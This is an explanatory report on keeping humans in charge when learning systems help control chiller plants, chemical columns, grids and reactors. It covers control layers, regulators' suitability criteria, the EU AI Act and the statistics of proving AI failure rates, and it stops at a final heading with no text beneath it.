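# AI in the control of power grids, nuclear facilities and factories: what keeping humans in charge requires

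## How grids, reactors and factories are controlled, and where a learning system can enter

Power grids, nuclear plants and factories run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of that software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Some of it now learns its behaviour from data, and people in the field usually mean these learning systems when they say AI. A bad output can wreck equipment, kill someone or black out a region, so engineers and regulators need to know what an AI can change and which safeguards still work when it is wrong. Both depend on where the AI sits in the control system.

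### One setpoint, from sensor to actuator

A chiller plant makes the cold water for a large building's air conditioning. In 2021 DeepMind and Google, working with the building-management company Trane Technologies, let a learning system run two of these plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The stakes were modest, but the control signals followed much the same path as in a refinery or a power station.

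*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the path from sensors through an AI to the cooling equipment. Sensors measure water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. Every five minutes the AI receives 50 such values and returns 12 settings. Some switch equipment on or off. Others are setpoints, target values for a controller to hold, such as chilled water at 42°F (about 5.6°C).

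The software generates about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings that respect fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicts how each combination would affect energy use and the plant readings that must stay within bounds. For each of these readings, let μ be the networks' average prediction, σ the spread between their predictions and u the permitted maximum. The software keeps a candidate only if μ + ασ ≤ u for every one of these readings, where α determines how heavily it penalizes disagreement between the networks. It usually chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalizing disagreement, but occasionally chooses one with less certain predictions to gather data.

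The chosen setpoint goes to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can alter the value before passing it on. Suppose the new target is half a degree colder. The chiller's own controller compares the target with its sensor's temperature reading and uses the difference to calculate a command for an actuator, a device such as a motor, valve or switch that physically acts. The water cools, the sensor reports a new value, and the controller corrects again. This cycle is called a control loop. It existed before the AI was added, and the AI changes only its target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if no available action is safe, the AI hands control back to the plant's ordinary rule-based program.

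In two three-month trials, the cooling systems used 9% and 13% less energy under the AI than under Trane's rules, and broke the operating limits about as often. The team alternated the two controllers daily and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This makes the figures fairly credible for those two sites, though both trials were field experiments rather than lasting rollouts.

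### The layers and their speeds

The loop inside the chiller is local control, the lowest layer. In factories and power stations, a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, often does this work. Supervisory control sits above it, collecting data from many local controllers and sending them setpoints. The chiller AI worked at this layer, replacing the rules that normally choose those targets. Within a single site, the supervisory layer is usually a distributed control system (DCS). Across a grid or pipeline, it is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which links a control centre to remote sites by cable, radio or satellite. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard US government reference, lists cycle times for these loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

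Operators in the control room watch displays, respond to alarms, change setpoints and can take manual control. The displays always lag slightly behind the plant. In one NIST example, the control centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, although an alarm in the field can interrupt the cycle.

The protection system is separate from these controls. In a chemical plant, it has its own sensors, logic and final devices, such as shut-off valves, and it forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from normal control so that a failure of one could not disable the other. Some newer products combine the two, but the same safety standard still applies to them. On the grid, protective relays serve a similar purpose. A relay measures current and voltage at one spot and signals a circuit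 breaker to open when it detects a fault, without waiting for the control centre. Relays must act quickly, and a fast one does so within one or two cycles of alternating current, each lasting about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

Frequency control is slower. All the generators in a connected grid turn in step, and their common speed sets the grid's frequency. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), published by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares frequency to the water level in a tank, which falls when customers draw more than the pumps supply. After a large generator fails, the inertia of the remaining machines limits how fast frequency drops. Frequency reaches its lowest point in the first few seconds, and automatic responses then stabilise it, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016). Much of that response comes from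 governors, devices on each generator that add power when frequency falls.

Governors act on local measurements alone. A control centre then adjusts generation, by hand or automatically, until frequency returns to its scheduled value. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) calls this secondary control. To guide it, each area's operators track the area control error, which combines the power flowing out of the area beyond what was scheduled with the frequency error converted into megawatts. Dispatch, which sets how much each power station should produce, operates over minutes and longer.

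The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how fast a grid can fail. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, reported from early data that generators totalling 2.2 gigawatts tripped in southern Spain within 20 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, describes fast rises in voltage and a cascade of generators disconnecting. The trade publication Digital Substation says the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. A control centre that polled its equipment once a minute would have received one or two sets of readings in that time, so anything meant to stop the cascade had to be in place beforehand.

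### Rules, learning and the role of people

All of these layers were heavily automated long before AI was added. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system carries out a specific task by rules fixed in advance. The regulators give the example of a reactor protection system, whose only function is to act when a measurement passes a defined limit. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The regulators add that a system can be autonomous without AI, and that much AI only supports human decisions.

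Learning systems also differ in whether they keep changing once in service. A frozen model keeps the same parameters until someone approves a new version. The chiller AI was adaptive. Luo and colleagues retrained it every day on all the data collected so far, partly because the plant kept changing as dirt built up in heat exchangers and sensors drifted.

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, seems to fit the frozen pattern. ENEOS Materials uses an AI from the control-systems company Yokogawa there, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the team trained the model on a simulator, put a new version into service after a maintenance shutdown in April 2022, and has since been preparing another while the current one runs. Yokogawa calls the model "self-learning", but the learning it describes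 took place on the simulator. A model is frozen, however often its owner retrains it, if each new version needs approval before it is used on the plant.

The same column has been run with AI in advisory use, where the AI recommends and a person decides and acts, and in closed-loop use, where the AI's output changes the plant without a person approving each action. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that for six months the AI proposed valve settings and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In January 2022 the team switched to closed-loop use by connecting the AI directly, and it ran the two valves for 35 days with no manual takeover.

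The word "closed" can mislead here, because control engineers apply it to any loop that corrects itself from its own measurements, with or without AI, such as the chiller's temperature loop. "Recommendations" can also mislead, because Luo and colleagues use it for setpoints that the building's control system accepted automatically every five minutes, which is closed-loop use by the definition above.

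Operators remain in the control room under closed-loop use, but their job changes. If an operator must approve each action, the AI cannot move the equipment without them, whereas an AI that is only supervised carries on unless the operator notices a problem and steps in. A manager told Yokogawa that during the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators rang several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

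The three nuclear regulators give much weight to whether a person can check the output within a reasonable time before it takes effect. Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes would require 96 rounds of approval a day, which is tedious but possible. Nobody can approve opening a breaker within two cycles of alternating current. The phrase "human in the loop" often covers both approval and supervision, so readers may need to check which one a writer means.

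### Terms for what surrounds the AI

A safety function is a task that must succeed to prevent or limit a hazardous event. One example is cutting off the steam to a distillation column when the column's pressure passes a set limit. Protection systems exist to carry out these functions.

Defence in depth means placing several independent layers between a fault and its consequences, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Control Global quotes Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, as saying that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." At Yokkaichi, hand-written limits restricted what the AI could do, and operators could switch it off. The existing alarms also stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action while conditions for it are unsafe.

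The layers help only as long as they fail separately. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent units together. The nuclear regulators give the example of one AI system installed at several reactors, which would all share any hidden error in it. Such a failure can also happen within one plant. If an AI and the limit meant to contain it rely on the same temperature sensor, both go wrong when that sensor drifts.

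Override is a person's ability to reject, stop or replace the AI's action in time to change the outcome. A stop button that an operator can reach only after the damage is done doesn't provide it. The Yokkaichi operators had override because they could stop the AI and return to ordinary control, and the process they were running changes over minutes.

Recovery is the return to a known good condition after a fault. For the distillation column, this can be as simple as going back to the previous version of the model, which the plant's staff told Yokogawa they would do if the next version disappointed them. Recovering a grid takes much more work. After the 90-second cascade of April 2025, restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

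An audit trail is a set of records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system received, what it did and which version was running at a given moment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the example of an AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Its log should include all inputs and outputs with their times. The agencies also want the AI to appear in the records under its own identity, which would let an investigator tell its actions from those of an operator or an ordinary machine. The log of an adaptive system, like the one in the chiller plants, would also need to identify each day's version.

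### Five places where AI can enter

Plant engineers often number the layers of a control system from 0, the sensors and actuators, to 5, the company's business networks. CISA and its partners find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5. Sorting AI by what its output does is more useful for the control of equipment, and gives five points where AI can enter.

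The first is forecasting. A model predicts tomorrow's electricity demand or the output of wind farms, and people or conventional software plan around its forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, lists better forecasts as a benefit of AI.

A monitoring model compares incoming measurements with normal behaviour and alerts an operator when the two differ. It often runs at the supervisory layer, using data from the whole process, but some newer local controllers can run a small pre-trained model.

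An advisory system goes a step further by proposing an action. ERCOT describes tools that would give its operators real-time recommendations when they have to respond quickly. The six months at Yokkaichi when people typed in the recommended valve settings are another example.

In setpoint control, the AI sends target values to the existing controllers, which then operate the equipment, as in the chiller plants. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports an agent that learned to control an advanced reactor plant during routine changes in operation, but only in a simplified computer model. In the closed-loop phase at Yokkaichi, the AI worked one layer lower and set the valve positions itself.

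The last entry point is protection. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by IEEE PSRC, an engineering society's committee on relays, lists among emerging applications neural networks that detect high-impedance faults. A live wire lying on dry ground, a typical example, can kill someone or start a fire but may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. A neural network that could open the breaker based on its own detection would be part of the protection system.

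## Which uses are judged unsuitable, and by what tests

A neural network that forecasts demand and one that opens a circuit breaker can have similar designs, but the second is far harder to justify. Since 2024, nuclear regulators, standards bodies, cybersecurity agencies and the European Union have published criteria for distinguishing such uses. The criteria overlap a good deal, but only the EU's are law, and the EU's main duties for AI in energy and water supply do not apply until December 2027.

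### Consequence, autonomy and time

In their joint paper of September 2024, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI by how much a failure would affect safety or security and by how much autonomy the AI has. Dividing each measure in two gives four regions. A failure would have little or no effect on safety in regions one and two, but could seriously affect it in regions three and four. The AI informs a person's decision in regions one and three, and acts with little human involvement in regions two and four.

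The line between regions three and four depends on whether people can check an output before it takes effect. An AI that helps engineers design a safety system or plan its maintenance falls in region three, because the engineers can take days to check its output. An AI-optimised control or protection algorithm falls in region four because, the regulators write, a person might be able to verify its outputs in principle, but perhaps not within a reasonable time.

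A model can therefore change region without anyone altering it. For example, the distillation AI at Yokkaichi moved from advisory to closed-loop use. In a process where a wrong setting could seriously endanger people, the same change would have moved it from region three to region four.

The regulators want a robust verification process for every region-three output, because having time to check helps only if the check finds the error. For region four, they say that either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it doesn't. It is hard to show that the AI will work properly, because nobody has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. The surrounding equipment therefore has to provide most of the protection.

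The regulators write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that "it would be very challenging to justify" using AI, and that in others conventional technology could not provide an effective backup. They do not name these applications. They also accept that better design and analysis methods may eventually show that AI is dependable enough, provided those methods are clearly demonstrated.

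It is easy to put a use in the wrong region. Suppose an AI reviews maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends dropping some jobs. The stakes are higher than they look, although the turbine is not a safety system. A neglected turbine may have more unnecessary trips, which can shut down the reactor and make its protection system act more often than it should. The regulators give this example to show how existing engineering practices may overlook an indirect risk.

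They also ask whether a job needs AI at all. Engineering standards favour the simplest possible technology, because engineers can then work out how it might fail. By that reasoning, a neural network would add little to a high-pressure cut-off that compares two numbers.

According to its disclaimer, the joint paper sets no requirements and is not guidance, and if one regulator accepts a use, the other two need not. Nuclear operators must still show their regulator that they have adequately controlled their risks. "Very challenging to justify" is therefore a fair warning of how an application might go, but not a ban.

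### Combinations with no known route

Process plants and factories rely on functional safety standards for the equipment and software that must work correctly to keep a plant safe. The mature standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. In a 2024 technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (usually called TR 5469), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC propose a way to classify AI that can affect a safety function.

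The first part of the scheme is a usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved with the safety function. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition with identical text, lists six levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | For example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network that trips a machine |
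| A2 | Works inside a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | Diagnostics on the system's own sensors |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can then make decisions automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety system, with no automatic decision-making | A tool that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser that changes how often protection has to act |
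| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | A model that runs in an isolated software environment |

The second part is a technology class, which depends on what engineers can demonstrate. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but extra requirements and methods, such as additional testing, can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods can cover the rest. One AI system can contain more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

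The Bureau of Indian Standards records that, at the time of publication, no known set of properties and methods would sufficiently reduce the risk of using Class III technology at levels A1, A2, B1, B2 or C. At level D, all three classes can be used, and the existing standards for safety equipment apply.

A separate restriction limits AI that learns in service to level D. At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. ISO/IEC explain that a model which keeps improving gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. The adaptive AI in the chiller plants would fit only at level D.

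For a plant that wants to use AI to save energy, whether the AI is at level C or D may matter more than the quality of the model. If the AI can push a distillation column closer to its pressure limit, the column's protection may have to act more often, and the AI is at level C. If separate limits keep the column well below that pressure, the owner can argue for level D. The regulators' turbine example would be level C, although the AI never interacts with a safety system.

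ISO/IEC present the whole scheme as an example, and its gaps reflect what engineers knew in January 2024. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements where the current document only describes. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing by the German standards body DIN, says Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard against AI, and AI as a tool to develop and verify safety functions. DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

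### Language models and direct control

In their December 2025 guidance, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its US and allied partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI can produce a plausible but false answer, which an operator might act on.

The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, as distinct from cybersecurity. Their warning covers a language model that decides whether a pump is safe to restart, but not one that drafts a work order for the pump. A model that summarises the pump's alarm history for the person deciding is a borderline case. The agencies don't exclude that use, but they point out that false information given to decision makers can itself lead to unsafe operating conditions.

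The guidance is less strict about other kinds of AI. It says AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and it advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment where no human is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. To make such use safer, it recommends that every process that depends on AI have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners set performance thresholds that trigger the change.

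In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also advise owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before buying AI, and to negotiate control over when the AI features in a vendor's product are on or off.

### Safety components in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI that it classes as high-risk, but doesn't ban its use. The high-risk class includes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

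The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI meant solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task has no safety function. However, an AI that runs a district-heating boiler for efficiency would still seem to qualify under the second criterion if its malfunction could burst the boiler.

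The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class in May 2026, before the new definition became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists two conditions that narrow the class. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive.

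The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the Commission's draft examples of which systems are high-risk. The Commission counts an AI that serves as a pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. It excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand, because separate systems handle the core safety functions, and a model that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It also excludes a model that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes. The Commission concedes that errors in those forecasts could affect grid stability but sees no direct link between the AI and potential harm.

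Some of these distinctions are hard to follow. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. An AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads is not high-risk either. The Commission reasons that the last two merely enrich an operator's decision, but the high-risk example also supports decisions. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft to mean that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because only its intended purpose counts, which makes the distinction harder still to apply. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether an alarm-analysis tool bought by a grid operator is high-risk.

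Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. For infrastructure, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so closed-loop use can comply. The safe halt will be the hard part, because stopping an AI that is controlling a boiler's pressure leaves the boiler running, and something else has to take over.

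These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including energy and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will follow the EU's machinery law instead.

If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. A utility could therefore install an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. An owner who retrains its system every year will need to know whether a new version counts as a significant change. Public authorities that use these older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to McCann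 FitzGerald.

### Bans, duties and advice

None of these documents bans AI from controlling a grid, a reactor or a factory. The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as generating intimate images of people without their consent, but none of its prohibitions is aimed at industrial control. The closest thing to a ban is in the functional safety standards that exclude AI, which ISO/IEC mention but do not name. A standard binds a company only where a law, licence or contract requires it.

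The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are legal duties, enforced with fines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which explain who has those duties, are not binding, and they note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. TR 5469 offers information, and the cybersecurity agencies offer advice. The nuclear regulators do not present their paper even as guidance, although nuclear law already imposes its own strict duties.

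In practice, "unsuitable" usually means that an owner could not make a convincing safety case. Owners can tell whether a proposal is suitable only by examining its details.

### Five questions and six cases

The documents ask for many of the same details. Five questions bring them together, though no regulator uses this exact list:

- **Severity:** What is the worst that a wrong output could cause, directly or indirectly?
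- **Time to verify:** Can a competent person check the output before it takes effect?
- **Independent barrier:** If the output is wrong, will something that does not rely on the AI or its sensors prevent the worst outcome?
- **Way back:** Can the plant return to conventional or manual control soon enough?
- **Record:** Can an investigator find out what the AI received, what it did and which version was running?

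A good answer to one question does not always make up for a bad answer to another. If the worst outcome is minor, ordinary engineering care is enough. If it is severe, the use needs an independent barrier or enough time for a real check, and preferably both. Without either, it is unsuitable, however good its records. The way back matters because a plant should not depend on its last barrier for longer than it must. Records alone prevent nothing, but the owner needs them to tell whether the other answers still hold.

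| Use | Worst outcome | Time to verify | Independent barrier | Way back | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand | Too little generation ready | Hours | Reserves and frequency control | Previous forecasting method | Simple | Suitable |
| Predicting turbine maintenance | Missed fault, extra reactor trips | Days | Turbine and reactor protection | Fixed maintenance schedule | Simple | Suitable if engineers review the jobs it drops |
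| Advising grid operators on switching | Wider blackout | Minutes or less | Relays, only in part | Existing procedures | Must include the operator's response | Suitable while operators have time to check |
| Sending setpoints to a chemical process | Fire or toxic release | Too little for each action | Separate trips and interlocks | Ordinary controller | Must identify the version | Suitable if the barrier covers every hazard the AI can create |
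| Opening a breaker on a fault that ordinary relays miss, with a frozen model | Live wire left on the ground, or needless loss of supply | None | None for the faults it misses | Switch it off and keep the relays | Must include missed faults | Possible as an addition to existing protection |
| Tripping a reactor, with an adaptive system | Release of radioactive material | None | The AI is itself the barrier | None in time | Version keeps changing | Unsuitable |

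AI used to plan maintenance can lead an owner to replace equipment too early or leave it in service too long. In their guidance, CISA and its partners work through a fictional proposal to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only maintenance risk they list is early replacement. The nuclear regulators' turbine example concerns a part left in service too long. An engineer who reviews only the jobs that the AI recommends would miss that error, so the review also has to include the jobs it leaves out.

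Of the first four uses, advice to grid operators has the weakest barrier. A chemical plant's protection system can usually shut the process down and leave it safe. On a grid, relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, but a blackout spreads when enough equipment is disconnected. In a cascade as fast as the Iberian one of April 2025, an operator would have no time to question a recommendation, so advice that is suitable in normal conditions may not be in an emergency, when operators would most want it.

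Whether AI is suitable for setpoint control depends on how carefully engineers match the safety barrier to the mistakes the AI could make. A high-pressure trip, for example, won't stop an AI from slowly feeding the wrong mixture into a reactor vessel at normal pressure. Engineers may have designed the existing trips around the mistakes that operators and ordinary controllers make, so they need to check whether the AI can make different ones.

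The fault detector is a harder case than the table suggests. If a neural network misses a fallen live wire that ordinary relays have also missed, people nearby are no worse off than they would be without it. The Bureau of Indian Standards allows for this at usage level C, which includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. The utility would still need Class II evidence for the model and would have to show that false alarms don't cut off customers too often. It could no longer make this argument if it patrolled its lines less because the AI was monitoring them, since the safety of the line would then depend on the detector.

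The adaptive reactor trip fails almost every test. It belongs in region four, nobody can check it in time, and TR 5469 does not allow learning in service inside a safety function, whatever the technology class. Freezing the model would remove that last objection and make the records easier to keep, but the AI would still be the barrier. An owner could put a conventional trip system behind it, but the safety case would then depend on the conventional system, and the owner would have to explain what the AI added.

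### What exclusion would cost

Banning AI from every hazardous process would leave in place the hazards that exist because people do a dangerous job or because conventional equipment does it badly. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. An AI that took over the work might damage the containment, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to the workers. They would accept the possibility of failure in such a case, while advising designers to plan how to recover from it.

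This is a good objection to a blanket exclusion, although none of these documents proposes one. It also implies that an owner judging severity should compare the AI's worst outcome with what happens now, including the injuries and radiation doses that people have come to treat as normal. The undetected live wire is a similar case outside the nuclear industry, since AI might detect some of the live wires that ordinary relays miss.

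The objection gives much less support to replacing a reactor's trip system with AI. Simple automatic systems already do this job, and engineers know how to analyse their failures. A learning system might save money and reduce stress on the plant by avoiding some unnecessary shutdowns, but a missed trip could do far more harm. Under the regulators' test, AI failure may be tolerable, particularly if the safety benefit "demonstrably outweighs" the risk. An operator can measure the radiation dose that workers avoid when AI is used in the glove box, but for the trip system it would have to show that the AI almost never fails when the reactor must be shut down, which is much harder to measure.

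## Why a learning system's failure rate is hard to establish

Engineers use safety integrity levels, or SILs, to specify how rarely a safety function may fail. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four levels. If a function acts only when something goes wrong, as a trip does, the level limits the probability that it fails on any one demand. If a function works continuously or very often, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour.

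| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The least that a function at this level must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Fails less than once in 10 demands, or once in 11 years of running |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Less than once in 100 demands, or once in 114 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Less than once in 1,000 demands, or once in 1,140 years |
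| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Less than once in 10,000 demands, or once in 11,400 years |

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* states the same bands in terms of risk reduction factors, from 10 to 100 at SIL 1 up to 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a distillation column would reach a dangerous pressure once every ten years without protection, a SIL 2 trip would cut that to less than once in 1,000 years. The limit applies to the sensor, logic and valve together, so any software among them can account for only part of it.

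Engineers seldom measure how much software contributes to a system's failure rate. IEC 61508 mostly recommends ways to develop the software, and Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated its reliability. Engineers can review each hand-written rule against the specification, but a neural network has no such rules, so its owner has to rely more on tests.

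### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a trip fails with probability p on each demand. The chance that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The tester wants a run long enough that a system this unreliable would pass with a probability of only a. Setting e^(−np) equal to a gives:

n = ln(1/a) / p

The confidence is 1 − a. At 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/a) is almost exactly 3, so the test needs about 3/p demands without a failure. The trip has to pass about 3,000 demands in a row to rule out a failure probability of 0.001, the upper limit for SIL 3, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.0001.

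The same formula applies to operating hours. Excluding a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours requires about 30 million hours of operation without one, or 3,400 years. A thousand identical plants could accumulate those hours in under three and a half years if they all ran the same version of the system.

These runs are just long enough to support a claim at the looser edge of each band. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) shows that an annex to IEC 61508 bases its test lengths on the stricter edge, which requires ten times as many demands. A failure makes the test longer still. About 4,750 demands with one failure support the same claim as 3,000 with none, but only if the engineers leave the fault in place, because fixing it creates a new version.

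By this rule, the 35 days (840 hours) without a takeover at Yokkaichi give 95% confidence that the AI needs a takeover less than once every 280 hours. Four years without a takeover would lower that limit to about once every 11,700 hours, well short of the 100,000 hours that SIL 1 requires. The AI did not have to reach any SIL, because the plant had separate protection.

The difficulty of establishing a system's failure rate is older than modern AI. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they took up the problem around 1990 because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing whether a system met that requirement would take about 340,000 years.

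### What has to stay the same

The formula assumes that the demands are independent, that they represent the demands the system will face later, that the software does not change, and that testers notice every failure.

Software does not wear out, but it still has a probability of failure because chance affects which inputs it receives. *A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Software Reliability*, which applies statistical testing to a control system at a US research reactor, explains that software fails when it has a defect and someone uses it in a way that triggers the defect.

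Daniels and Tudor think this reasoning is usually misleading. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then failed the next day. Ladkin and Littlewood accept the statistics but set strict conditions, including that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. In their example, a specific combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job. If a new user's inputs differed from the old ones only by including that combination, the new user would see failures that never appeared in the earlier records. All four would therefore reject a supplier's claim that simply cites millions of trouble-free hours.

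For any controller that runs continuously, it is doubtful that each hour of operation counts as an independent test. One hour at a chemical plant is much like the next, so 2,000 hours of operation during a mild summer provide far fewer than 2,000 separate tests. In closed-loop use, the AI's own actions also affect the inputs it receives next.

Drift means that the test cases no longer represent the real ones. Suppose a model that advises a grid operator fails in one of every 100,000 cases in ordinary weather but one in 100 during heatwaves. If 1% of its cases occur during heatwaves, it fails in about one in 9,000 overall. If that share rises to 10%, it fails in about one in 1,000, even though the model itself has not changed. One remedy is to estimate a failure probability for each type of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for learning components. The owner then needs enough data for each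 type, including the rare ones.

Retraining changes the software. The chiller AI received new parameters every day, so engineers could collect at most 24 hours of evidence on each version. At 95% confidence, a day without failures excludes only failure rates above one every eight hours. Daniels and Tudor would let engineers keep earlier evidence if the engineers can justify why a change does not invalidate it. With hand-written code, engineers may be able to show that the changed lines have no effect on the trip. This is much harder to show for a neural network, because retraining can alter every parameter at once.

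### Why a second copy adds so little

A common way to improve reliability is to install two units, either of which can shut the plant down. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. But two copies of one frozen model that receive the same readings give the same answer. If one misses a dangerous condition, so does the other, and the pair still fails once in 1,000 demands.

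Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let β be the share of each unit's failures that also disable the other. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate ones that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001, the results are:

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both units fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 demands |
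| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 100% | 1,000 demands |

Even if only 1% of failures are shared, the pair fails about 11 times as often as independence would predict. No table gives this shared fraction, β, for two neural networks, and showing by testing that it is low would take about as many demands as testing the pair directly.

Engineers can try to reduce the overlap by making the units different. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, lists different development teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and types of AI as ways to do this. Using different teams helps less if both train on the same plant's records, because those records contain no examples of an accident the plant has never had.

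Diversity has also improved reliability less than hoped in ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs written independently to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Hatton later estimated from these data that three versions with a majority vote were 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version. With fully independent failures, three versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands would be over 300 times as reliable as one.

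### Starting from an assessor's prior confidence

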